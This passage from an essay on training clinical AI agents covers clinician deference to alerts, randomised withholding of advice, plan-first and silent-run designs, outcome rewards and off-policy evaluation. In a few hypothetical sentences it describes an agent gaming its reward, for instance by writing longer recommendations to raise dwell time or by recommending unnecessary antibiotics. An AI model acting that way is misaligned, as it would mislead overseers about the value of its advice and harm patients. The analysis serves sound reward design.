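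Search engineers can estimate how rank affects clicks partly because the same page may appear at different ranks for the same search. In a clinic, the closest equivalent to rank is prominence. The same recommendation could be the first item in a list or the fifth, a pre-ticked order or an empty box, an interrupting alert or a line in a side panel. If clinicians accept it far more often when it is prominent, for similar patients, some of those acceptances are due to the display. This comparison is fair only if the display varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. If the software reserved interrupting alerts for the sickest patients, for example, the effect of prominence would look larger than it is. Randomising the display is the most reliable way to avoid this problem.

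Clinicians also differ, so one pair of values for the whole hospital might not fit any of them. Search researchers have begun to study biases that vary between users, for example in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025).

Deference also magnifies small errors in the acceptance rate, so the correction is least reliable in clinics with high deference, where it would be most useful. When d is 0, a one-point error in the acceptance rate changes the estimate of q by 1.4 points. When d is 0.9, α is only 0.07, and the same error changes the estimate by 14 points.

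A more basic difficulty is that a clinician isn't always a fair judge of whether advice is correct, whereas someone searching the web can usually judge whether a result is what she was looking for, once the effect of rank is removed. Removing the effect of prominence shows what the clinician would accept from a less prominent display, which may just be what she usually does. For the earlier treatments H and B, clinicians who checked accepted the right one 30% of the time and the wrong one 70% of the time. α is negative in this case, so a correction that assumed it was positive would push the agent further towards the wrong treatment.

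### How long clinicians look at the advice

The other approach is to look for signs of deference in each response. Record systems can log how long an alert stays on the screen, a measure that McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Alert dwell time*. If a clinician accepts a complicated recommendation in one second, she probably hasn't read it.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured how quickly clinicians responded to 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. They took about as long to accept an inpatient alert (a median of 2.2 seconds) as to cancel one (2.5 seconds). Most of these alerts were about missing data or forgotten tasks, and the study excluded drug-interaction warnings,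 so clinicians might pay more attention to a recommendation to start a drug.

Clinicians may respond to an alert quickly for several reasons. Elias and colleagues suspect that many alerts closed in under two seconds were closed out of habit, but accept that clinicians may recognise a familiar message and respond sensibly. When the health system introduced a new blood-pressure alert, the median response time fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month and then remained at 6. Clinicians might have stopped thinking about the alert, or might only have learned where to click. A quick acceptance could also be well informed if the clinician had reviewed the chart before the advice appeared.

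A long time spent on an alert is also ambiguous. Inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice took a median of 7.1 seconds, partly because of the typing. Elias and colleagues couldn't determine whether time spent was related to an alert's effectiveness or to changes in care.

Even tracking clinicians' eyes doesn't solve this. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in the mock ward described earlier. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. But the number of fixations did not correlate strongly with how much the advice changed their prescriptions. With so few physicians, the study could have missed a real link.

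Nagendran and colleagues measured the influence of AI advice by dividing the change in a physician's dose by the difference between the recommended dose and the original one. If a physician planned 10 units, the AI advised 20 and the physician gave 15, the influence was 0.5. A hospital could calculate this from its own logs if clinicians entered a dose before seeing the advice. The result would show how far they moved towards the advice, but not whether they were right to do so.

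### Whether clinicians check another source

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) compared logs of when students checked a drug reference with a known right answer. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe a list of drugs for each of several fictional patients. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient. The software either warned about it, missed it and warned about a safe drug instead, or was switched off. Students could open the reference at any time, and the system logged when they did.

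The figures for the two kinds of warning allow a rough calculation of how much a student's response revealed:

| Did the student open the relevant drug reference? | Followed a correct warning | Followed a false warning | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 92.5% | 45.9% | 2.0 |
| No | 91.0% | 82.8% | 1.1 |

If 85% of warnings were correct, a warning accepted without opening the reference would have an 86% chance of being correct, and one accepted after opening it would have a 92% chance. This is good evidence that a log of what people open can separate weak acceptances from stronger ones. But checking has limits, because nearly half of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false warning still followed the warning.

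The software also reduced checking. When it missed the dangerous drug, students opened that drug's page in only 15% of cases, compared with 47% when the software was off. Time spent reading references was a weaker clue. Students who followed a false warning spent 23.6% of the task on references, compared with 29.7% for those who didn't, a difference too small to classify individual decisions reliably.

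The students were under no time pressure and were told to use only the reference provided. An experienced doctor may not need to look up a familiar drug, or may check on a phone or ask a pharmacist, neither of which appears in the log. The students who opened the reference may also have been more careful or already suspicious. In that case, opening it would still predict correctness, but might no longer do so if a hospital made everyone open the page before accepting.

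### Workload and setting

There is little evidence that clinicians defer to software mainly when they are busy, so ignoring responses from busy periods probably wouldn't remove most of the deference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same students, found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected how often they followed wrong warnings or missed dangers that the software had missed. A further analysis found that students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, perhaps because they weren't checking. However, students spent a smaller share of their time on references in the harder tasks, so workload could still matter in a clinic where the pressure is greater.

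Override rates vary with the clinician's seniority, the severity of the patient's illness and the setting. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Residents overrode 64% of them and faculty 56%. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a small study of 119 alerts in an English hospital, found that prescribers were less likely to override blood clot alerts outside ward rounds than during them. Developers can use such differences to decide where to look for deference or habit, but not to determine which group or setting produces better labels, because neither study assessed whether the overrides were right.

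### Written reasons for overrides

Free-text comments can be more informative. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, studied what clinicians typed when they overrode alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. For 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, they checked a sample of the comments against patients' charts and the rules' logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 more needed improvement.

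One rule prompted doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, and a doctor replied that "cyclosporine is eye drops!", a form that needs no such monitoring. Another rule triggered a low-potassium alert whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the hospital fixed that rule, weekly low-potassium alerts fell from 977 to 474.

Aaron and colleagues then tested whether software could find the faulty rules. Ranking rules by how often clinicians commented on them was no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.49. Ranking them by the share of comments with words or punctuation that expressed irritation scored 0.72, and a simple trained classifier scored 0.74. Of the 20 rules ranked highest by share of irritated comments, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection.

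This validation is useful, but it checks whether a rule malfunctioned, not whether each override was right. Reviewers also used the comments to find the faults, so they may have missed faults that nobody complained about. Comments on overrides also can't reveal uncritical acceptance, and a clinician who defers to the system has no reason to write a comment.

Many hospitals would have less text to work with. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed a comment for fewer than one in 200, and 68% of these comments were meaningless strings of letters. Drop-down reasons can still help a little. In the trial by Samal and colleagues, doctors overrode 15.1% of all alerts with the reason "will review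 chart", so a developer could exclude those overrides.

### Acceptance that never varies

Singh and colleagues suggest looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary, using a measure called entropy. If a clinician accepts a share p of recommendations, her entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a clinician's decisions to accept or reject recommendations is 1 when she accepts half of them, 0.29 when she accepts 95%, and 0 when she accepts all. A low value could identify the early-career clinician who accepts nearly everything. But this version of entropy depends only on the acceptance rate, so it is 0.57 for both the careful service and the trusting one.

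A better test would be to have experts review a few dozen recommendations, then compare how often a clinician accepted the good ones and the bad ones. Developers could use the same sample to check the other clues, for instance whether acceptances made in under two seconds are more often wrong. None of the studies described here did this with practising clinicians and an AI agent.

Even a well-calibrated clue may stop working once it becomes part of the reward. If developers count an acceptance only when the clinician spent at least ten seconds on the recommendation, the agent could earn more reward by writing longer recommendations, which take longer to read whether or not anyone checks them. Discarding quick acceptances, much as Adam and colleagues discarded suspect patients, would also change the mix of cases. Clinicians may respond quickly to routine advice because it is plainly right,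 and an agent trained only on slow responses would learn little from those cases.

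## Experiments that show what the recommendation changed

The corrections in the last section all start from clinicians' responses to advice they had seen. An experiment can also show what the same clinicians do for similar patients without seeing the advice. The most direct way to do this is to hide some recommendations at random.

### A trial with 1,000 encounters in each group

Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent makes a recommendation in each of 2,000 encounters. The software stores every recommendation but shows clinicians only those from 1,000 randomly chosen encounters. Experts who don't know which recommendations were shown then judge whether each one was correct. They find 850 correct and 150 wrong in both the shown and hidden groups.

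| Recommended action taken | Advice shown | Advice hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice is correct (850) | 807.5 (95%) | 680 (80%) | 127.5 |
| When the advice is wrong (150) | 82.5 (55%) | 15 (10%) | 67.5 |
| Total (1,000) | 890 (89%) | 695 (69.5%) | 195 |

Clinicians ordered 890 of the 1,000 recommended actions, an acceptance rate of 89%. They would have taken 695 of those actions without the agent, so its advice added 195, about a third of which were wrong.

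Whether this does net good depends on how much a wrong action costs. If c is the harm from a wrong action divided by the gain from a right one, the net benefit per 1,000 encounters is

127.5 − 67.5c

This is positive only when c is below about 1.9. An unnecessary blood test might do much less harm than a useful one does good. Giving a drug to a patient who could get ketoacidosis from it might do far more harm. Even with 1,000 encounters in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the threshold would be roughly 1.4 to 2.5, so a hospital that puts c near 2 would need a larger trial.

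The calculation doesn't require knowing d, s or w. Busy shifts, sceptical clinicians and very sick patients should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups comes from showing the advice.

### Turning the difference into a reward

The same comparison can replace acceptance in the agent's reward. Let Y be 1 if the clinician takes a recommended action that is correct, −c if she takes one that is wrong, and 0 if she doesn't take it. If the software shows each recommendation with probability p, the reward is

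Y/p when the advice is shown, and −Y/(1 − p) when it is hidden

When p is one half, the agent gains 2 points for a right action if the clinician saw the advice and loses 2 if she didn't. Many of the right actions rewarded in the shown cases would have happened anyway, and the penalties in the hidden cases subtract them. If c is 2, the average reward in the example is −0.0075 per encounter, whereas an acceptance reward would average 0.89.

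The agent now gets no reward for advice that changes nothing. In the earlier example of one suggestion per visit, if both suggestions are correct, suggesting the blood-pressure drug renewal would earn 30 points per 1,000 visits and suggesting the SGLT2 inhibitor would earn 200. The agent would now suggest starting the SGLT2 inhibitor.

The expert judgments are essential because rewarding the agent for every decision it changes would, in this example, favour wrong advice three to one. Showing a wrong recommendation raises the chance that clinicians take the recommended action by 45 percentage points. Showing a correct one raises it by only 15, because clinicians already take most of the right actions.

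The reward also covers how the agent presents its recommendations. Suppose the agent adds warnings to the doubtful ones, so that clinicians who see its recommendations take 93% of the right actions and 20% of the wrong ones. Acceptance falls from 89% to 82%, but the advice now adds 110.5 right actions and 15 wrong ones, and with c at 2 the net benefit rises from −7.5 to 80.5.

A reward that jumps between 2 and −2 is noisy, so developers would probably estimate the difference for each type of recommendation and train on those estimates. They would also have to keep measuring, because an updated agent gives different advice.

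Random withholding is one of four designs that could be used in this clinic:

| Design | What it would find in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide recommendations at random | Showing advice adds 127.5 right actions and 67.5 wrong ones | Some patients miss useful advice |
| Record the clinician's plan first | Which decisions changed, and in which direction | Extra time, and a different way of working |
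| Run the agent silently | 85% of its advice is correct, and clinicians take 69.5% of the recommended actions unaided | No patient benefits, and nobody learns how clinicians respond |
| Seed errors | Clinicians accept 55% of wrong advice | Deception, and a risk to patients outside a simulation |

### Alerts hidden at random

Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tested an alert in three UCLA Health hospitals. The alert discouraged doctors from repeating HbA1c, a blood test for long-term blood sugar, within 30 days. When a doctor began such an order, the software silently assigned the patient at random to have the alert shown or hidden. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients whose alert appeared (10%) and 104 for the 161 whose alert stayed hidden (65%).

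The alert's log alone would have overstated its effect. Doctors dismissed the alert 34 times by clicking "lab still needed", so judging by clicks, they accepted the advice for 80% of patients. They never signed 16 of those 34 orders, which raises compliance to 90%. But doctors in the hidden group, who saw no alert, also left 35% of their orders unsigned, so the alert prevented about 54 tests per 100 patients. Nobody judged whether each test was unnecessary, so this trial fills in the bottom row of the first table but not the two rows above it. One doctor who dismissed the alert mentioned a pancreas transplant, which may have been a good reason to test again.

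NYU Langone Health began a programme of rapid randomised tests in January 2018. Health systems often keep ineffective programmes running for years because nobody has evidence that they fail, according to *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (2019). *Learning health systems in primary care* describes how NYU tested ten existing practices in one year, including vaccine prompts and telephone scripts. *Using Rapid Randomized Trials to Improve Health Care Systems* draws on more than 20 such projects.

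Some of NYU's tests compared two versions of an alert without including a group that got no alert. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) tried three messages to persuade clinicians to counsel smokers, based on extra income, evidence or the institution's priorities. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the messages. In the first round, clinicians accepted the income message 27% of the time and the evidence message 21%, but the practices that got the income message had already been accepting the old alert more often (26% against 21%). Austrian and colleagues regret leaving out a control group. A test like this can show which version clinicians accept most, but not how much counselling any version added.

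Their flu vaccine alert shows the risk of measuring only acceptance. In a randomised test, clearer wording made almost no difference to how often the alert appeared. The team then removed the button that let nurses dismiss the alert without giving a reason, so a nurse who hurriedly clicked "accept" would automatically order the vaccine. Alerts fell by 64% and acceptance rose sharply, but the vaccination compliance rate at discharge was lower, at 87.7% compared with 90.8% in the previous round. The team hadn't randomised this change and the two rounds covered different months, so the change may not have caused the drop.

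A trial can also show that an alert achieves little. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* summarises PROMPT-LIPID, in which researchers randomly assigned 96 clinicians to receive alerts about cholesterol treatment or no alerts. Across 2,500 patients, clinicians in the alert group intensified treatment slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

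PROMPT-LIPID randomised clinicians, while the UCLA trial randomised patients. Randomising patients gives a more precise answer for the same number of encounters, but a clinician may learn from one alert and apply the lesson when the next is hidden, so the comparison understates the alert's effect. At UCLA this could have affected few decisions, since only 25 of 249 clinicians saw patients in both groups. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers because an officer couldn't realistically switch between having the tool and not having it. They still had to exclude 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups.

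The result also depends on what help clinicians have when the agent's advice is hidden. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians write treatment plans for nine cases each. Their plans scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI agent that used the same knowledge base. Search alone therefore achieved about 60% of the agent's apparent gain. The scores measured how fully a written plan met experts' requirements, so they don't show that patients would do better. A hospital whose clinicians already look things up should let them do so when the agent's advice is hidden too.

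### Asking for the clinician's plan first

Random withholding gives the net number of decisions that changed, but not which ones. If a clinician writes a plan, reads the advice and then revises the plan, the plans before and after the advice can be compared for each patient.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used this design for 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers drafted a plan, received feedback on it from a language model and could then revise it. An on-site physician then examined and treated the patient independently. The physician later rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which came first. The workers' plans never affected treatment, so bad advice from the model couldn't harm anyone.

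The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw very little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the first drafts, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the feedback, a change that was not statistically significant. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

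The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that would bring their plans closer to the physician's. An agent trained on those choices would have learned very little about which of its recommendations were good, however satisfied the workers were.

The answer also depended on who judged the plans. For 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physician's harm rating was high or had changed a lot, academic doctors also reviewed the written notes. They judged that the model's feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have better understood long-term risks, especially from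 high blood pressure, or that the on-site physicians may have known which patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment. In the worked example, a different panel could also move some recommendations from the correct row to the wrong one, which would change the reward.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on whether the AI or the physician answers first. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after reading the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A trial that randomly hid the AI would have shown the average gain but not the cases that got worse.

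Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, not significantly different from the 82% for those who answered before seeing it, but they did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians may have gained by relying on it more. Asking for an independent plan could therefore deprive patients of some benefit when the agent is very good. The 75% baseline may be a little low, because the physicians who answered first knew a second opinion was coming and might have put less effort into their initial answers.

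Writing a plan first took 57 seconds longer per case in Everett and colleagues' trial. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when they excluded the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. At 80 recommendations a day, an extra 92 seconds each would add about two hours of work, although most recommendations are simpler than these cases. AI Consult largely avoids this extra time because officers have to enter their plans in the record anyway. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without it.

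Clinicians who answer first may also defend their answer against good advice, as the dermatologists in the earlier study did. The AI can echo the clinician's plan too, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, instructions to disregard the plan didn't always prevent this. A developer could avoid this by having the agent store its recommendation before it receives the plan.

### Reading a scan once or twice

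Radiologists can likewise see the AI's result as they read a scan or read the scan alone first. The order matters because an AI's mistake can lead radiologists into errors they wouldn't have made unaided, as Michael Bernstein, who studies how radiologists use AI, said in an interview with AJMC (2026). Recording one reading before the radiologist sees the AI's result and another after would show such an error as a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

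In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, Bernstein and colleagues tested how the order of reading a scan and seeing the AI's result affects a radiologist's legal risk. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case. Jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a single reading may look to jurors like passive deference to the AI.

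This gives clinicians a reason of their own to record a first opinion, which would also help developers. But mock jurors don't hear weeks of evidence or decide a real person's damages, and the effect is unknown for cases where the AI misses the abnormality, according to a news report in AJMC (2026). A clinician who records a first reading mainly for legal protection might also do it carelessly, which would make it a poor record of her unaided judgment.

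### Running the agent silently

An agent runs silently when its recommendations for current patients are hidden from clinicians. Reviewers can then estimate q, and the orders show what clinicians do unaided.

In the worked example, a silent run would show that clinicians already take 680 of the 850 right actions and 15 of the 150 wrong ones. The agent could therefore add at most 170 right actions and 135 wrong ones per 1,000 encounters. A hospital would know those limits before exposing any patient to the advice. If clinicians already took 840 of the right actions, the agent could add at most 10 more and might not be worth installing.

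A silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to recommendations, and d is undefined until they have a recommendation to defer to. The hospital also needs a rule for what happens when the silent agent detects a serious danger that the clinician has missed, because staying silent is hard to defend if someone on the project can see the warning.

Decision-support software can also run silently to prepare for a randomised trial. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that finds people with a positive antinuclear antibody test, which can be an early sign of autoimmune disease. The alert randomly assigns them to groups in a study of whether a risk model leads to faster diagnosis.

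### Seeding errors

The other designs depend on the agent's natural mistakes, which become rare as it improves. To find 100 errors, reviewers have to read about 670 recommendations if 15% of the advice is wrong, and 2,000 if 5% is wrong. Researchers can instead plant errors, as in the trials of flawed ChatGPT advice described earlier. About 100 responses to planted errors, two from each of 50 clinicians, would be enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 55% to within 10 percentage points.

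The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, which reviewers could collect from a silent run and place in simulated cases. They should also be rare enough that clinicians don't start looking for them. The test should include correct recommendations too, since a clinician who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. To measure how many mistakes the advice causes, researchers also need a group that sees the same cases without it. In the worked example, 10% of clinicians make the wrong choice unaided, so the advice accounts for only 45 of the 55 percentage points.

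Simulation does not establish how clinicians behave on a ward. A hospital could plant an error in live software if it could intercept the order every time, for example by having the system block it and tell the clinician at once. Even then, a clinician could cause harm by telling the patient or a nurse about the plan before signing the order, and a delay to the right treatment could also do harm. Errors such as a duplicate blood test would be relatively safe to plant, but clinicians' responses to them may not reveal much about how carefully they check a dangerous drug. Simulation seems better for serious errors, even though it is less realistic.

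### Would clinicians and patients accept this?

Adam and colleagues, who simulated the feedback loop described earlier, doubt that clinicians would accept randomised advice. This is a strong objection to showing random treatments, but hiding advice at random is milder because clinicians then decide as they did before the agent arrived. In the Kenyan trial, 103 clinical officers worked under such an arrangement, with the whole tool either present or absent. The UCLA trial is weaker evidence of acceptance because nobody told the doctors they were in a study.

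Withholding advice that is known to help may also be unethical. NYU's team took this view after finding obvious flaws in their flu alert, and gave the improved version to every nurse instead of randomising it. UCLA switched its alert on for all eligible patients when the trial ended. But this objection applies only if the benefit is known, and a high acceptance rate doesn't establish that. In the worked example, if c is 3, the patients whose clinicians see the advice are worse off. Withholding is hardest to justify for warnings with an established and serious purpose, such as those about severe allergies, and a hospital could exempt those from the start.

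Hospitals have handled consent in different ways. UCLA's ethics board decided that the project was not human-subjects research and needed no review. *Rationale and design of the THIRST Alert feasibility study* describes a London trial of an alert suggesting that heart-failure patients drink less. Patients could opt out verbally because the risk was low. *Oversight on the borderline* (2015) argues that local leaders may be able to oversee minor changes that create minimal risk. Hiding a reminder about a repeated blood test fits that description, but hiding or varying an agent's advice on which drug to start often won't, and would then need fuller review.

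These experiments take a moderate amount of staff time and money. UCLA needed about 340 hours of staff time to install the software and run its first trial, plus an extra licence from Epic, and staff must retest the custom code before each upgrade. Later trials can reuse most of this work. For a clinical agent, paying experts to judge whether its recommendations are correct would probably be the larger expense.

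### Showing withdrawn advice again

Randomisation can also bring back advice that an agent has wrongly dropped, which can't happen if clinicians never see it. The agent keeps logging the dropped recommendation whenever it would apply, and the software shows it to a small random share of clinicians.

As another hypothetical example, suppose the agent stopped recommending the SGLT2 inhibitor after a few early overrides, and the clinics see 500 eligible patients a month. The software now shows the recommendation for 5% of them, or 25 patients. Clinicians start the drug for 15 of those 25, and for 10% of the 475 patients whose clinicians don't see the advice. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points, give or take about 20, so one month is enough to show that the advice would change many decisions. If reviewers also judge the advice correct, the agent should start giving it again.

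NYU's shingles-vaccine filter could have used the same method. Showing a random 5% of the alerts it hid would have added about 770 alerts during its trial and shown whether any group of patients was losing a useful reminder.

Developers would have to restrict the random display to recommendations that guidelines or reviewers support, because trying out any low-ranked treatment would expose patients to advice the agent had dropped for good reason. When training on the results, developers should weight each response by the inverse of the rate at which the software shows that advice, so a response to advice shown 5% of the time counts 20 times. Without this weighting, the many old overrides would outweigh the few new acceptances.

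A hospital can also keep hiding 5% of an established agent's advice to see whether the effect changes as clinicians get used to the agent. In the worked example, this would measure the 19.5-point difference in actions to within about 9 points over 2,000 encounters, compared with 3.5 points for an even split, but clinicians would still see the advice for 95% of patients.

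## Patient outcomes as the reward and as the check

The experiments in the last section still needed experts to judge which of the changed actions were right. Patients' later health seems a more direct measure, since the advice is meant to improve it. A developer could reward the agent when the patient survives or stays out of hospital, whatever the clinician thought of the recommendation. This reward would not favor a treatment just because it is common. But outcomes arrive late and depend on many things besides the advice, and serious ones are rare.

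### What one patient's outcome reveals

In the heart-failure example, the SGLT2 inhibitor cuts the risk of hospital admission by about 26%. Suppose that 10% of eligible patients would be admitted within a year without the drug and 7.4% with it. An agent that recommends the drug gets its reward whenever a patient stays out of hospital for the year, but 90% of patients would have done so anyway. Staying out of hospital is only 1.03 times as likely with the drug as without it. It is therefore even weaker evidence that the advice was right than an acceptance from clinicians who defer nine times in ten, for which the ratio was 1.08.

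Outcomes from many patients can provide strong evidence. Treatments H and B, discussed earlier, led to bad outcomes in 10% and 7% of patients, so a randomised comparison would need about 690 patients on each treatment for the difference to exceed two standard errors. When nobody deferred, the difference in acceptance needed only about 11 responses to each recommendation to exceed that threshold, but it favoured H, the worse treatment.

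Outcomes are also slow to arrive. Singh and colleagues would update their reward model about once a month, so the agent could change twelve times before the first one-year outcomes arrived. A shorter follow-up period provides the reward sooner but misses later benefits. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert about his heart rate. The clinical officer listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home instead, he might have seemed fine two weeks later, and a reward based on those two weeks would have been the same as if she had heard the murmur.

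### Missing patients and misleading substitutes

Outcomes can also be missing for most patients. Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult, which came before the randomised trial, covered 39,849 visits. The clinics phoned patients eight days after each visit and got answers for about 39% of them. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall difference would have disappeared if the patients who didn't answer had done a third of a percentage point worse in the AI group than in the other group.

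Developers may therefore prefer a surrogate, an easier-to-measure stand-in for the outcome they care about. Penda's callers also asked whether patients had gone to another clinic or pharmacy, which could indicate that their care had failed. But patients did so less often when physicians judged that they had been given inappropriate drugs (7.9%) than when all their drugs were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that this depended on whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. An agent rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

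Counts of diagnoses can mislead too. In the later randomised trial of AI Consult, officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suspect that the tool identified some patients as already having diabetes rather than being at risk. If so, a reward for each at-risk patient found would have given the tool a lower score for identifying them correctly.

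### When sicker patients get different treatment

Even complete and accurate outcome data can make the wrong treatment look better, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients who received treatment H or treatment B before any agent was in use. Half were mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors preferred B for the severe cases.

| Patients | Received H | Bad outcomes with H | Received B | Bad outcomes with B |
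|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 450 | 18 (4%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Severe (500) | 250 | 40 (16%) | 250 | 30 (12%) |
| All (1,000) | 700 | 58 (8.3%) | 300 | 31 (10.3%) |

B is better for both kinds of patient but looks worse overall, because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. An agent trained on the bottom row would learn to recommend H.

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well a new policy would do from data collected under an old one. Its simplest method is inverse-probability weighting. Let b(a | x) be the probability that doctors gave treatment a to a patient with record x, and let π(a | x) be the probability that the new policy would recommend it. If Y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate of bad outcomes under the new policy is

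V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] Yᵢ

where the sum covers all n patients. If the new policy always gives B, patients who received H get a weight of zero. Doctors gave B to one in ten mild patients, so each of those patients counts ten times, to stand in for the nine who received H. Each severe patient who received B counts twice. The estimate is therefore (1 × 10 + 30 × 2)/1,000, or 7%. The same calculation for a policy that always gives H comes to 10%, so the weighting recovers the right order.

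It does so only under some demanding assumptions:

- **The record includes everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.** If it left out severity, the analyst would have to use the same probability of receiving B, 30%, for everyone. The estimates would be 10.3% for B and 8.3% for H, which is the wrong order again.
- **Doctors gave each treatment to some patients of every type.** If no mild patient had received B, no weighting could show how mild patients do on it.
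- **The estimated probabilities are accurate.** If a model put the chance of a mild patient receiving B at 5% instead of 10%, the one bad outcome in that group would count 20 times, and the estimate for B would rise to 8%.

Large weights also make the estimate imprecise. That one mild patient accounts for a seventh of the estimate for B. With 1,000 patients, the difference between the two policies is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

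Deference makes this worse once the agent is in use. In the earlier example, when clinicians deferred in 90% of decisions and the agent recommended H, only 3% of patients received B, so each of those patients would have to count about 33 times. Records from before deployment may be more useful for comparing treatments than the much larger log from after it.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment strategies from patient outcomes is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 from other hospitals.

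The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, from up to a day before the onset of sepsis until two days after it. They assigned the patient at each step to one of 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results. They also sorted the doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, into five levels each, for 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The algorithm estimated how patients moved between groups after each action, then calculated which actions led to the highest expected reward.

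This reward does not rely on surrogate measures, but it gives only one number for up to 18 decisions. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' policy, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

The lower mortality doesn't prove that the recommended doses saved lives. Doctors usually give no vasopressor to patients whose blood pressure is adequate. A system that also recommends none will match those doctors, and its matched patients will mostly survive because they were less ill. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that such comparisons can make even a policy of no treatment look good.

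The estimated value was stronger evidence because it used a form of inverse-probability weighting, but this method multiplies the weights across a series of decisions. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, the chance that they follow the policy through all 18 steps is about one in 262,000. Even if they choose it 80% of the time, fewer than 2% of patients receive the whole recommended course. A few unusual patients can therefore determine the result. Testing on other hospitals guards against overfitting to one dataset, but it doesn't remove confounding if doctors in both places respond to signs of illness that aren't in the records.

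Later work examined whether the recommendations were safe. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinicians to define four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the four categories, with no significant difference in the other. When the team added safety constraints to the reward and retrained the system, it became safer. So rewarding survival alone had not taught the system everything that clinicians knew about avoiding danger. The study didn't test whether patients live longer when doctors follow the advice, which would take a prospective trial.

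### How successful advice changes the data

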